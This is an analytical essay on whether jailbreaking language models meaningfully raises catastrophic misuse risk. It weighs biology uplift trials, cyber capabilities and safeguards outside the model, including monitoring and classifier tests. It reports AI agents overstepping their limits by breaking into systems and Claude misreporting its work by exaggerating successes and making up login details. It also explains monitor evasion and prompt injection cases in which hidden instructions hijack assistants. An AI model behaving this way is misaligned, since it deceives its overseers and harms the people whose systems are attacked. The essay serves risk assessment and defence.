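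## What a malicious user could do with a jailbroken model

The danger of a jailbreak depends on how much it adds to what a malicious user can already do. To threaten humanity, the jailbroken model would have to let a person do far more damage than any terrorist group has ever done.

### Technologies that a few people could use to destroy a great deal

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, governments could not rid the world of metal and glass, and they could not keep the method secret for long because other scientists would discover it too. Most people would never use it, but a few would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or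 just to see what happened.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no institution reliably solves global problems, and human motives are so varied that some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world economic output by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

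A technology can create this kind of vulnerability by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If the same team could instead make a biological agent in that year that would kill billions after a single release, he expects somebody would destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

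The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computers. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extreme cases. Bostrom's argument does not depend on a steady trend, since a single discovery could change the situation suddenly. But without a trend, there is little evidence about how likely such a discovery is.

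A language model can supply knowledge, advice and, if it operates tools, skilled work on a computer, but not physical materials such as plutonium. A jailbreak could therefore matter on Bostrom's scale only where a lack of knowledge or skill is what stops small groups from causing mass destruction.

The risk also depends on how much a jailbroken model improves an attacker's chance of success. Suppose ten groups a year try to make Bostrom's biological agent, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. On average, one group will succeed every 100,000 years. If a jailbroken model doubled each group's chance, the average wait would be 50,000 years. If it raised the chance to one in a hundred, the wait would be ten years. When the odds start this low, a small improvement adds little risk. The greater concern is a model that removes the main obstacle or leads many more groups to decide that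 an attempt is worthwhile.

### Answers that anyone could have looked up

*Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the practical threat from a jailbroken model is "negligible" because jailbreak studies mostly elicit information that people already have, such as how to make a bomb. The paper points to AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests built from existing human knowledge.

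This is a good criticism of those tests. A high success rate on AdvBench shows that a model's refusals fail, but not that this puts anyone in more danger. The conclusion about jailbroken models in general does not follow, because the tests are limited by the questions researchers chose. A person with a public recipe may still fail because they don't understand a step or can't work out what went wrong, and a model can answer questions about their particular mistake. Researchers have to test with people whether this helps enough to matter.

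Cui and colleagues propose a different test, ExistBench, made up of 2,138 passages, half in Chinese and half in English. In each passage, an AI assistant has turned against humans and is about to describe what it will do. The model being tested continues the passage as if it had written the beginning itself, which gets round its training to refuse. Another AI model scores the continuation from 0 to 100 per cent for hostility and for the real threat it poses. On the English passages, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 66 per cent for hostility and 40 per cent for threat, even when instructed to be a loyal assistant. On requests from AdvBench, it scored about 8 per cent for hostility and 6 per cent for threat.

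ExistBench also offered the models a choice between tools for protecting people and tools for destroying them, and the models often chose the destructive ones. But the study assumes that a model has access to tools capable of threatening humanity's existence. Getting such a tool is the hard part of any real attack, and a model that continues a story about launching missiles does not help anyone get one. ExistBench is therefore no better than the older tests as evidence of what a malicious user could achieve.

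### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is the field where extreme harm from a small group is easiest to imagine, because a pathogen can spread by itself. The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

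Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks involved a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

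The models seem to have helped with some of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, and did so about six days sooner than the other group, where 55.3 per cent succeeded. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range is 0.74 to 2.62, however, so the models might have made success less likely.

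The transcripts help explain the small effect. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong when participants had to assemble DNA. Beginners would have had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

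The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to testing how much a very good jailbreak would help a novice. The small benefit is therefore more reassuring than if the models had blocked questions. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

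The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and could treat the tasks separately. It was harder in others, because participants were beginners with only eight weeks, while a real group could have more time and include someone with training. The models tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about what trained people could do with the models of late 2026.

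### A trial with an actual jailbreak

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a smaller trial that tested a jailbreak directly. Twenty-four people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They did no laboratory work. One group of eight had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak.

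Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only the internet, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak did get the model to answer virology questions, so it probably made the answers much less useful. With only eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks damage a model's abilities this much. Later tests by Zhu and colleagues support that warning, since some jailbreaks reduced a stronger Claude model's accuracy very little.

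The two trials also measured different things. An unprotected model clearly improved written plans, but similar models did little to help novices do the lab work. A test that only measures whether a model can explain a procedure or help write a plan will therefore tend to overstate the danger from beginners.

Whether one failure would be devastating also depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that keep working and barely reduce the quality of the answers. It admits that it may be wrong, because an attacker might get most of the benefit from one good plan and then carry it out without the model.

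### Biological thresholds in 2026

Developers also test each new model to decide whether its biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

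In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 that autumn, again with some uncertainty. Only vetted users get Mythos. The public version, Claude Fable, runs on the same underlying model behind stricter safeguards, which block most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A good enough jailbreak of Fable would therefore give an attacker roughly what Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

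Anthropic again decided in November 2026 that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report from any of these exercises has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overstating the originality of small variations on existing work.

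Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody has said what result would cross the threshold. He doubts that this method would detect when a model became dangerous enough. This is a serious weakness because, if scores rise a little with every release and there is no defined limit, a developer can always conclude that the latest increase did not cross the threshold.

By these judgements, the gain from jailbreaking a leading model has grown since Hong and colleagues ran their trial, particularly for people who already have skills and money. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Such research is a long way from a weapon, and the disclosure does not establish how much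 Claude helped. But we cannot learn much about skilled users like these from the trials with novices.

### Espionage and hacking

Unlike a biological attack, a cyberattack can be carried out entirely on a computer. A model that operates tools can do the work itself, so the user has much less to do than if the model only gave advice.

In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude two months earlier in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators got round Claude's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. They broke into only a few of the targets, but Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. Claude also exaggerated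 its successes and sometimes made up login details, so the operators had to check its claims.

This was the kind of misuse that jailbreak researchers had warned about, and the attackers were real and well organised. But the campaign aimed to steal information, which states had been doing for decades with human hackers, and Claude mainly saved labour. Saving labour can still matter a lot on Bostrom's account, because a technology that makes moderate harm extremely easy will produce many incidents.

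Models have since become much better at this work. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls Critical. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
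- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when a person has given it only a general goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system. These tests measured capability, so they do not show how much damage a criminal could do with the public version. OpenAI restricts the most advanced cyber work to selected testers and defenders.

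A malicious member of the public would have to jailbreak the model to use those abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the improvement extends to longer tasks. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 per cent of requests, though this figure does not account for any safeguards outside the model. As the model becomes more capable, each failure is more useful to an attacker, so a lower failure rate does not necessarily mean a lower risk.

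Jailbreaking a closed model may give an attacker a head start of only about half a year. The computer scientist Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), that open-weight models stay about six months behind the best closed ones. He expects an open-weight model to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Anyone could then have those abilities without a jailbreak.

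Defenders can use the same head start. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published software flaws in a test by Anthropic. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but also that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's rate of discovery, so many bugs clearly remained. Defenders also have to get fixes installed, which can take much longer in a hospital or a power station than in a browser that updates itself.

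### From a terrible attack to an unrecoverable one

The misuse harms that researchers and lawmakers discuss are usually far smaller than an existential catastrophe. In a study by Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars' worth of damage. Casper thinks such an event will happen eventually and that the risk may be credible within months or a year or two. Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people, some 24 million times as many as 50. Even a correct forecast of a major terrorist event would therefore be almost no evidence about whether a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale will happen.

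Even a catastrophe that killed 1.2 billion people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom mentions a separate version of his hypothesis that concerns extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but he uses a lower threshold in the rest of the paper because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government. People who cite the paper as an argument that technology will let small groups end humanity are claiming more than he does.

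A malicious user could most directly cause an existential catastrophe with an engineered virus like those that worry Nielsen and Carlsmith, if it killed everyone or left survivors too few and scattered to recover. But killing almost everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. The disease would have to reach islands, ships and remote settlements, and overcome both natural resistance and quarantine. A jailbroken model would have to help design a virus that does not exist in nature, which is closer to the CB-2 threshold than to helping a novice copy a known virus.

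There is also some reason to think that a small number of survivors could recover. Bostrom notes that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in the last ten thousand years. A pandemic that killed 99.9 per cent of people would therefore leave roughly as many as were alive ten thousand years ago, and the descendants of those early people built everything we have now. Survivors of a modern pandemic would start with books, tools and domesticated crops, but they would lack the specialists and supply chains that keep most of those tools working, so the comparison doesn't show how likely recovery would be.

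Recovery could also fail if the knowledge behind the attack survived. In the worst version of Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb. As civilisation recovered, people would regain the ability to make the weapons and might destroy civilisation again. A world that kept repeating this cycle would have permanently lost most of its potential, although people would still be alive. A copy of a capable open-weight model could similarly preserve dangerous biological knowledge, if anybody still had the equipment to run it.

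This cycle depends on the lack of an adequate defence. Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability ends once some technology makes it affordable to prevent unacceptable damage, and he is unsure whether that is possible for nuclear weapons. The prospects seem better for disease, because vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would work against many pathogens. The response to an attack could also do permanent damage. Bostrom thinks a general defence against easily made weapons would require constant surveillance of everyone, and a government that gained such powers after a pandemic might use them to make itself impossible to remove.

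Hacking alone seems less likely to prevent recovery. People can restart power stations and restore records, and even if a long blackout killed many people across a continent, other continents could help. Hacking could matter more by raising the risk of another catastrophe, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue AI in general could. For example, Bostrom describes how a technology that exposed missile submarines to attack could give nuclear powers a reason to strike first. An AI model that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces might have a similar effect. But a government able to use such a model against another nuclear power would probably have its own model without safeguards, so it wouldn't need a jailbreak.

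## What safeguards outside the model can stop

Someone who has found a jailbreak for a closed model still has to use it on a service the developer runs. The developer can read the requests and answers, withhold an answer the model has produced, ask for a passport, close the account and call the police. A prompt that gets past the model's training does not necessarily get past these safeguards.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts current safeguards into five practices. Two change the model itself by filtering dangerous material out of its training data and training it to refuse. Two others, monitoring and access control, work on the service around the model. The fifth is testing before release, which helps a developer decide whether to release a model and with what protection.

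OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, arranges a similar list by the stage a model has reached. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely. Protections against misuse by the public come later. The early safeguards matter most for the loss-of-control route, because a model able to escape might do so before its public release. These safeguards have not been reliable so far. The Harvard Gazette reports that in 2026 AI agents belonging to four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of American and Australian systems, some of them run by governments.

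### What each layer can see

The layer closest to the model consists of real-time safety classifiers. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers in its May 2025 safeguards report. These are language models trained to block information an attacker would need to make certain weapons. They check both sides of the conversation, but they have to be fast and use little compute because customers are waiting for the answer. Because they are language models, adversarial prompts can fool them too. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against routes to a weapon that it did not focus on.

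Slower, more powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards and can detect a jailbreak that the first set missed. By then the attacker already has an answer, which may be all they needed, but detection can still stop an attacker who has to ask more questions.

An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless. Some business customers use Claude on terms that prevent Anthropic from keeping their data, and older safeguards for these customers screened only one request at a time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a test version of a system that looks for patterns across requests while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen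 login details between sessions. The new system alerts the customer's security staff, and nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations. The alerts should help against a dishonest employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions, but they would probably do little if the customer were the attacker.

Account checks assess the user instead of the text. Anthropic lets some organisations use its models without the real-time blocks on answers, after its staff check whether they are legitimate and keep their systems secure. An attacker could pose as such an organisation or steal its access key, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys and for jailbreaks sold on black markets. For ordinary accounts, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag suspicious content and behaviour. It also warns that the company may withdraw access, though this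 does little to deter someone who can open another account under a different name.

Finally, developers repair safeguards outside the model when somebody breaks them. In 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. It expected to fix many weaknesses in one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, but more fundamental ones might take weeks or months. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. An attacker who needed weeks of advice would keep losing access, but could save questions for the days when a jailbreak worked. Someone who kept a jailbreak secret might use it for longer, though Anthropic considers this unlikely because so many other people are looking for the same weaknesses.

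Anthropic aimed to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and explicitly did not promise to block every path or stop every attempt. This is a sensible aim for most dangers, but it would not satisfy anyone who believes that a single successful attempt would be devastating.

### One detection can be enough

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether layers like these could replace robust models. Aidan O'Gara (2023) argued in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* that misuse could cause a catastrophe, that the models of the day did not reliably refuse to help, and that a decade of research had produced few lasting defences. He wanted researchers to put more effort into adversarial robustness. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in a comment, which he later expanded into *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024). He agreed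 that robust models would help, but thought developers could prevent catastrophic misuse of the models they host even if those models were no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

For biology, Greenblatt would start by removing the dangerous subjects from the main model's training data. Users who needed that knowledge would apply for access to a separate model, prove their identity and pay perhaps five times as much. Several AI monitors would check their conversations. One might see only the requests, another only the answers, and others a randomly reworded version, so a text that got past one would be less likely to get past the rest. Human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. The developer would permanently ban anyone the experts caught seeking help with a biological weapon and report them to the FBI.

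The plan relies on attackers being unable to practise against the monitors. They should learn that the monitors caught them only when they lose their account, so they would have to prepare on other models and hope that the method carried over. Real-time blocking weakens this protection, because attackers who see an answer blocked know to try something else. Greenblatt suggests some blocking as an optional extra and accepts that trade-off.

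In his example, a catastrophic attack requires 100 dangerous queries, and the monitors have only a 5 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance that they miss all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so they catch the attacker about 99.4 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts favour the defender here because detecting a single query is enough to catch the attacker.

The result depends heavily on how many queries the attack needs:

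| Dangerous queries needed | Chance of escaping detection if monitors catch 5% of queries | If they catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 30 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | less than one in a billion |

Greenblatt assumes that an attacker would need at least hundreds of queries, while Anthropic's report mentions dozens. With 50 queries, about 8 per cent of attackers would escape monitors that catch 5 per cent of queries. Bringing this back down to 0.6 per cent would require monitors that catch about 10 per cent of queries, which still seems modest.

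A model that could solve the whole problem in a few answers would be much harder to guard. In a footnote, Greenblatt considers a case with 1 to 30 queries and says that it might be a crux of the disagreement. One reader replied to his post that a model better than human experts might make real progress on a vague request for a terrible weapon. Such a model would also attract governments, which can already hire experts as able as today's models but might want help that no human can give. Greenblatt answered that AI may have transformed the world before that point. He made an exception for specialised systems that design drugs or viruses. He suggested that a person could check every request to them, but still found the prospect "pretty scary overall".

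Hacking differs because the damage usually builds up over many crimes. Greenblatt reasons that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not vastly better than they are would add to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. To keep the damage below $100 million, it might be enough to prevent more than 100,000 criminal queries, so a few successful jailbreaks would hardly matter. But by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's Astra could find serious flaws in well-protected systems, which makes his assumption about models' ability much less secure.

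### Two hundred attackers and one blind spot

A 0.6 per cent chance of escape is low for one attacker, but if 200 people each try independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. Greenblatt anticipates this objection and proposes requiring the developer to shut down the biology service or make the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models.

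The rule works well if the attackers come one after another. The chance that someone escapes before the monitors catch a fourth person is then only about 2 per cent. If all 200 start in the same week, most may have finished before the investigations begin, and the chance of at least one escape stays close to 70 per cent. Greenblatt suggests suspending users with many suspicious queries while they wait for human review, which would stop attackers sooner.

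All of these figures assume that each query gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the attacker. But an attacker who has found one good disguise will use it every time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's method hides every query from the monitors, and that otherwise they catch each query with 5 per cent probability. The chance of escaping detection is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.006, or about 10.5 per cent. The average detection rate per query falls only from 5 to 4.5 per cent, but the attacker is nearly 18 times as likely to escape.

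If 200 attackers share the same method, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they all escape, the chance that at least one escapes rises only from about 70 to 73 per cent, but the average number who escape rises from about 1 to 21. Greenblatt's emergency rule would not help if they all escaped, because it takes effect only after the monitors catch somebody.

Greenblatt's main protection against this kind of failure is to use several different monitors. How well this works depends on how different their weaknesses are. He can't determine that from the arithmetic, so he proposes an experiment. Several teams of biologists and jailbreakers, who know the general design, would each try to make about 50 varied dangerous queries without a very high probability of getting caught. This would test the whole service, including its ability to stop people from practising, and a developer would learn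 more from it than from the success rate of a single prompt.

### The cost of watching everybody

O'Gara replied that Greenblatt's plan still depends on automated monitors, so it becomes more expensive or less effective if attackers can fool them. A developer could avoid this only by hiring people to read everything. He estimated the cost for a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription, assuming 10 queries a day and 15 seconds to check each. Reading one user's queries would take an hour and a quarter each month. That would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour, or $18.75 at $15 an hour, which is almost the entire subscription fee.

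He also considered Google's roughly 3 trillion searches a year. Checking them all at one cent each would cost about $30 billion, or around two thirds of his estimate of Google's profit from search. He thought a cautious company might accept that cost, but others would resist it.

Automated monitors could cut the bill by 99 per cent if they could reliably discard 99 per cent of queries as safe. O'Gara doubted that they could, because attacks on detection systems often succeed in 50 to 100 per cent of attempts. In his original post, he described how an attacker might get past a monitor that reads only the model's answers by asking the model to copy out a second adversarial text that fools the monitor.

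Greenblatt thought those success rates did not measure how well his plan would work. The people who achieved them could probably keep trying until something worked, whereas his plan would ban them early and would need to catch only one query in 20. O'Gara conceded this about the research he had cited but said others had done about as well against models with several defences. He expected bans to help a lot, but as far as he knew, Claude did not then ban people for attempting misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan.

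He also thought that Claude 2 could probably achieve the detection rate in Greenblatt's example. He still worried that new attacks, especially through images, would make monitoring harder. Greenblatt replied that some monitors could ignore the images and read only the text of the answer, since instructions for a weapon look dangerous regardless of the question. By the end, they disagreed less about whether monitoring could work than about how much safety more robust monitors would add.

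Greenblatt's example also limits how much the experts have to read, by allowing the monitors to flag only 0.1 per cent of innocent queries. Suppose a biology service receives a million queries a day, 100 of them dangerous. The monitors would flag about 1,000 innocent queries and five dangerous ones. Reading these at O'Gara's 15 seconds each would take about four hours, compared with more than 4,000 hours for the full million. An expert would need longer than 15 seconds to judge a virology question properly, but the workload would still be manageable. The harder problem is that only about one in 200 flagged queries would be dangerous, and a tired reviewer could easily miss it.

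### What tests of the classifiers found

Anthropic's 2025 report gives some idea of how real monitors compare with these assumptions. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. They saw an automatic grade for each answer. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours and a minimum of 33. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three hours to get the eighth. So going from one answer to all eight was very hard, although participants could practise as much as they liked.

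For seven of the eight questions, the answers participants obtained were less detailed on average than those from a model without safeguards. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass, so the comparison probably overstates how much the jailbreaks damaged the answers. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

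The classifiers that Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller and had to block fewer innocent requests, so the company warned that they might be easier to fool. It ran several automated tests on them:

- Anthropic applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, which produced about 10,000 test cases. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent.
- On a collection of attacks that had drawn detailed answers from an early version, they scored 98.3 per cent. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing scored 93.1 per cent.
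- They blocked every prompt, or the answer to it, from an internal trial about planning a biological attack.
- On two public sets of biology questions, they blocked only 64.6 and 72.3 per cent. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the people who wrote those sets left out the most dangerous material.

Rates above 98 per cent make the 5 per cent in Greenblatt's example look very cautious, but nearly all of these attacks were already known, and a competent attacker would look for a new one. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking got almost all of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers. A system can therefore stop almost every known attack and still miss nearly every query from someone with a new method, which is the shared blind spot from the calculation above. Later review or an account check might still catch that person.

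Tests of complete services in 2026 also had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's prepared attacks but not AISI's adaptive ones. Neither result shows how long an attacker could continue before losing their account, which is the figure most important to Greenblatt's argument.

Repairs can be quick once the developer has examples of an attack. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its testers into an earlier and a later half. It had language models write variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half and trained a new classifier on them. Attacks from the later half then succeeded 0.53 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days longer. Both halves came from the same testing programme, so the result is better evidence about variations on a known method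 than about a completely new one. Anthropic expects some future attacks to get round these defences entirely.

The repair also made the classifier block more harmless questions. In a set of harmless questions on advanced biology, the share blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Most people never ask such questions, so the rate for all users would be far lower, but a working biologist might find about one in five questions blocked. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce these errors.

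Wrongful blocks and bans also affect safety, because users can leave. Another reader of Greenblatt's post imagined a student who engineers viruses to make vaccines and keeps losing access for looking like a terrorist. The student would switch to a less careful competitor and might pay more for it. If many customers did the same, a developer could gain business by ignoring risks. Malicious users could also go where the safeguards are weakest. A single company can't solve this by improving its own classifiers.

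### Models without a service around them

An attacker can run an open-weight model without the developer's real-time classifiers or account checks, and the developer cannot review the conversations later. The developer also cannot fix the copies that people already have. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can get past its built-in safeguards by jailbreaking it or training it further. Greenblatt says that his plan does not help with these models at all.

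Attackers often don't need a jailbreak to misuse an open model. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that further training to remove a model's safeguards or sharpen its harmful abilities could cost hundreds of dollars, or at most a few thousand. Attackers may not even have to do this training, because other people routinely remove the refusals from new open models and upload the results. Casper said a search on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, would find about 15,000 with their refusals removed.

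The remaining two of GovAI's five practices are filtering the training data and testing the model before release. A model not trained on certain virology papers cannot repeat them, whatever the prompt. But Casper points out that the knowledge needed for legitimate virology also helps people create harmful pathogens, so filtering makes the model less useful to honest researchers. A determined group could also try to train the missing knowledge back in. Testing helps only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that does badly. Greenblatt thinks models that make biological weapons much easier to build should not be released openly until defences against such weapons are strong enough or other steps in making them are hard enough.

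Even strict rules about release may only delay the problem. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that restrictions may have a place in a broader strategy. But she argues that focusing mainly on stopping the spread of models that people could misuse is a mistake, especially over more than a couple of years. If Casper is right about how quickly open models catch up, the safeguards on a closed model can restrict access to each new ability for only about half a year.

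According to the Belfer Center paper that Casper co-authored in 2026, a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably come from an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers of closed models have a good set of tools, from refusal training to monitoring individual users. He thinks that if they use all of them, it is not particularly hard to make a model very secure, though not perfectly secure, against consistent misuse.

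His forecast fits FAR.AI's finding that some leading closed models are far easier to break than others. But if only the most capable model could make an attack possible, attackers may have no easier model to jailbreak until the others catch up. During those months, a jailbreak of that model would matter far more than the thousands of uncensored models that anyone can download.

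## The case for putting present misuse and security first

Adversarial prompts already help people steal data and take over AI agents. Nobody is known to have used one to cause mass deaths or to start an AI system that people could not shut down. One can argue that developers and governments should deal first with the attacks they can see, because the larger danger depends on capabilities and events that nobody has observed. Defenders who work on present attacks also find out sooner whether their fixes work.

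Concern about AI misuse is older than ChatGPT. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. For example, AI could tailor fraudulent emails to each victim, which had previously taken a skilled person's time. They focused on digital, physical and political security, and their case for action did not depend on a threat to humanity's survival.

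### Attacks on people who use AI agents

Kai Greshake and colleagues showed how this could work with language models in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). They hid instructions in a web page, and Bing's chatbot, which could read the page a user had open, followed them and tried to get personal details out of the user. In test applications they built, an injected instruction could return later through the model's stored notes or spread by email to other people's assistants.

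Companies have since connected such models to far more of their data. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and leak confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

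In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a programming assistant, and users downloaded it about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that anyone could hijack the AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports by putting instructions in a report's title, and from there work towards the credentials used to publish new versions. The unauthorised version installed another AI agent on users' computers. That agent was not malicious, but the attacker could have installed something much worse.

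The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. It compared the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat form input only as data. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, because it processes both in the same way. The centre therefore advised developers to limit what a hijacked model can do.

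These cases are a good argument for working on prompt injection now. They are a weaker argument for working on jailbreaks, because a lot of present misuse doesn't require one. A fraudster can ask for a persuasive email about an overdue invoice, and the model has no reason to refuse. Even the spies who used Claude in 2025 got past its refusals mainly by posing as legitimate security testers.

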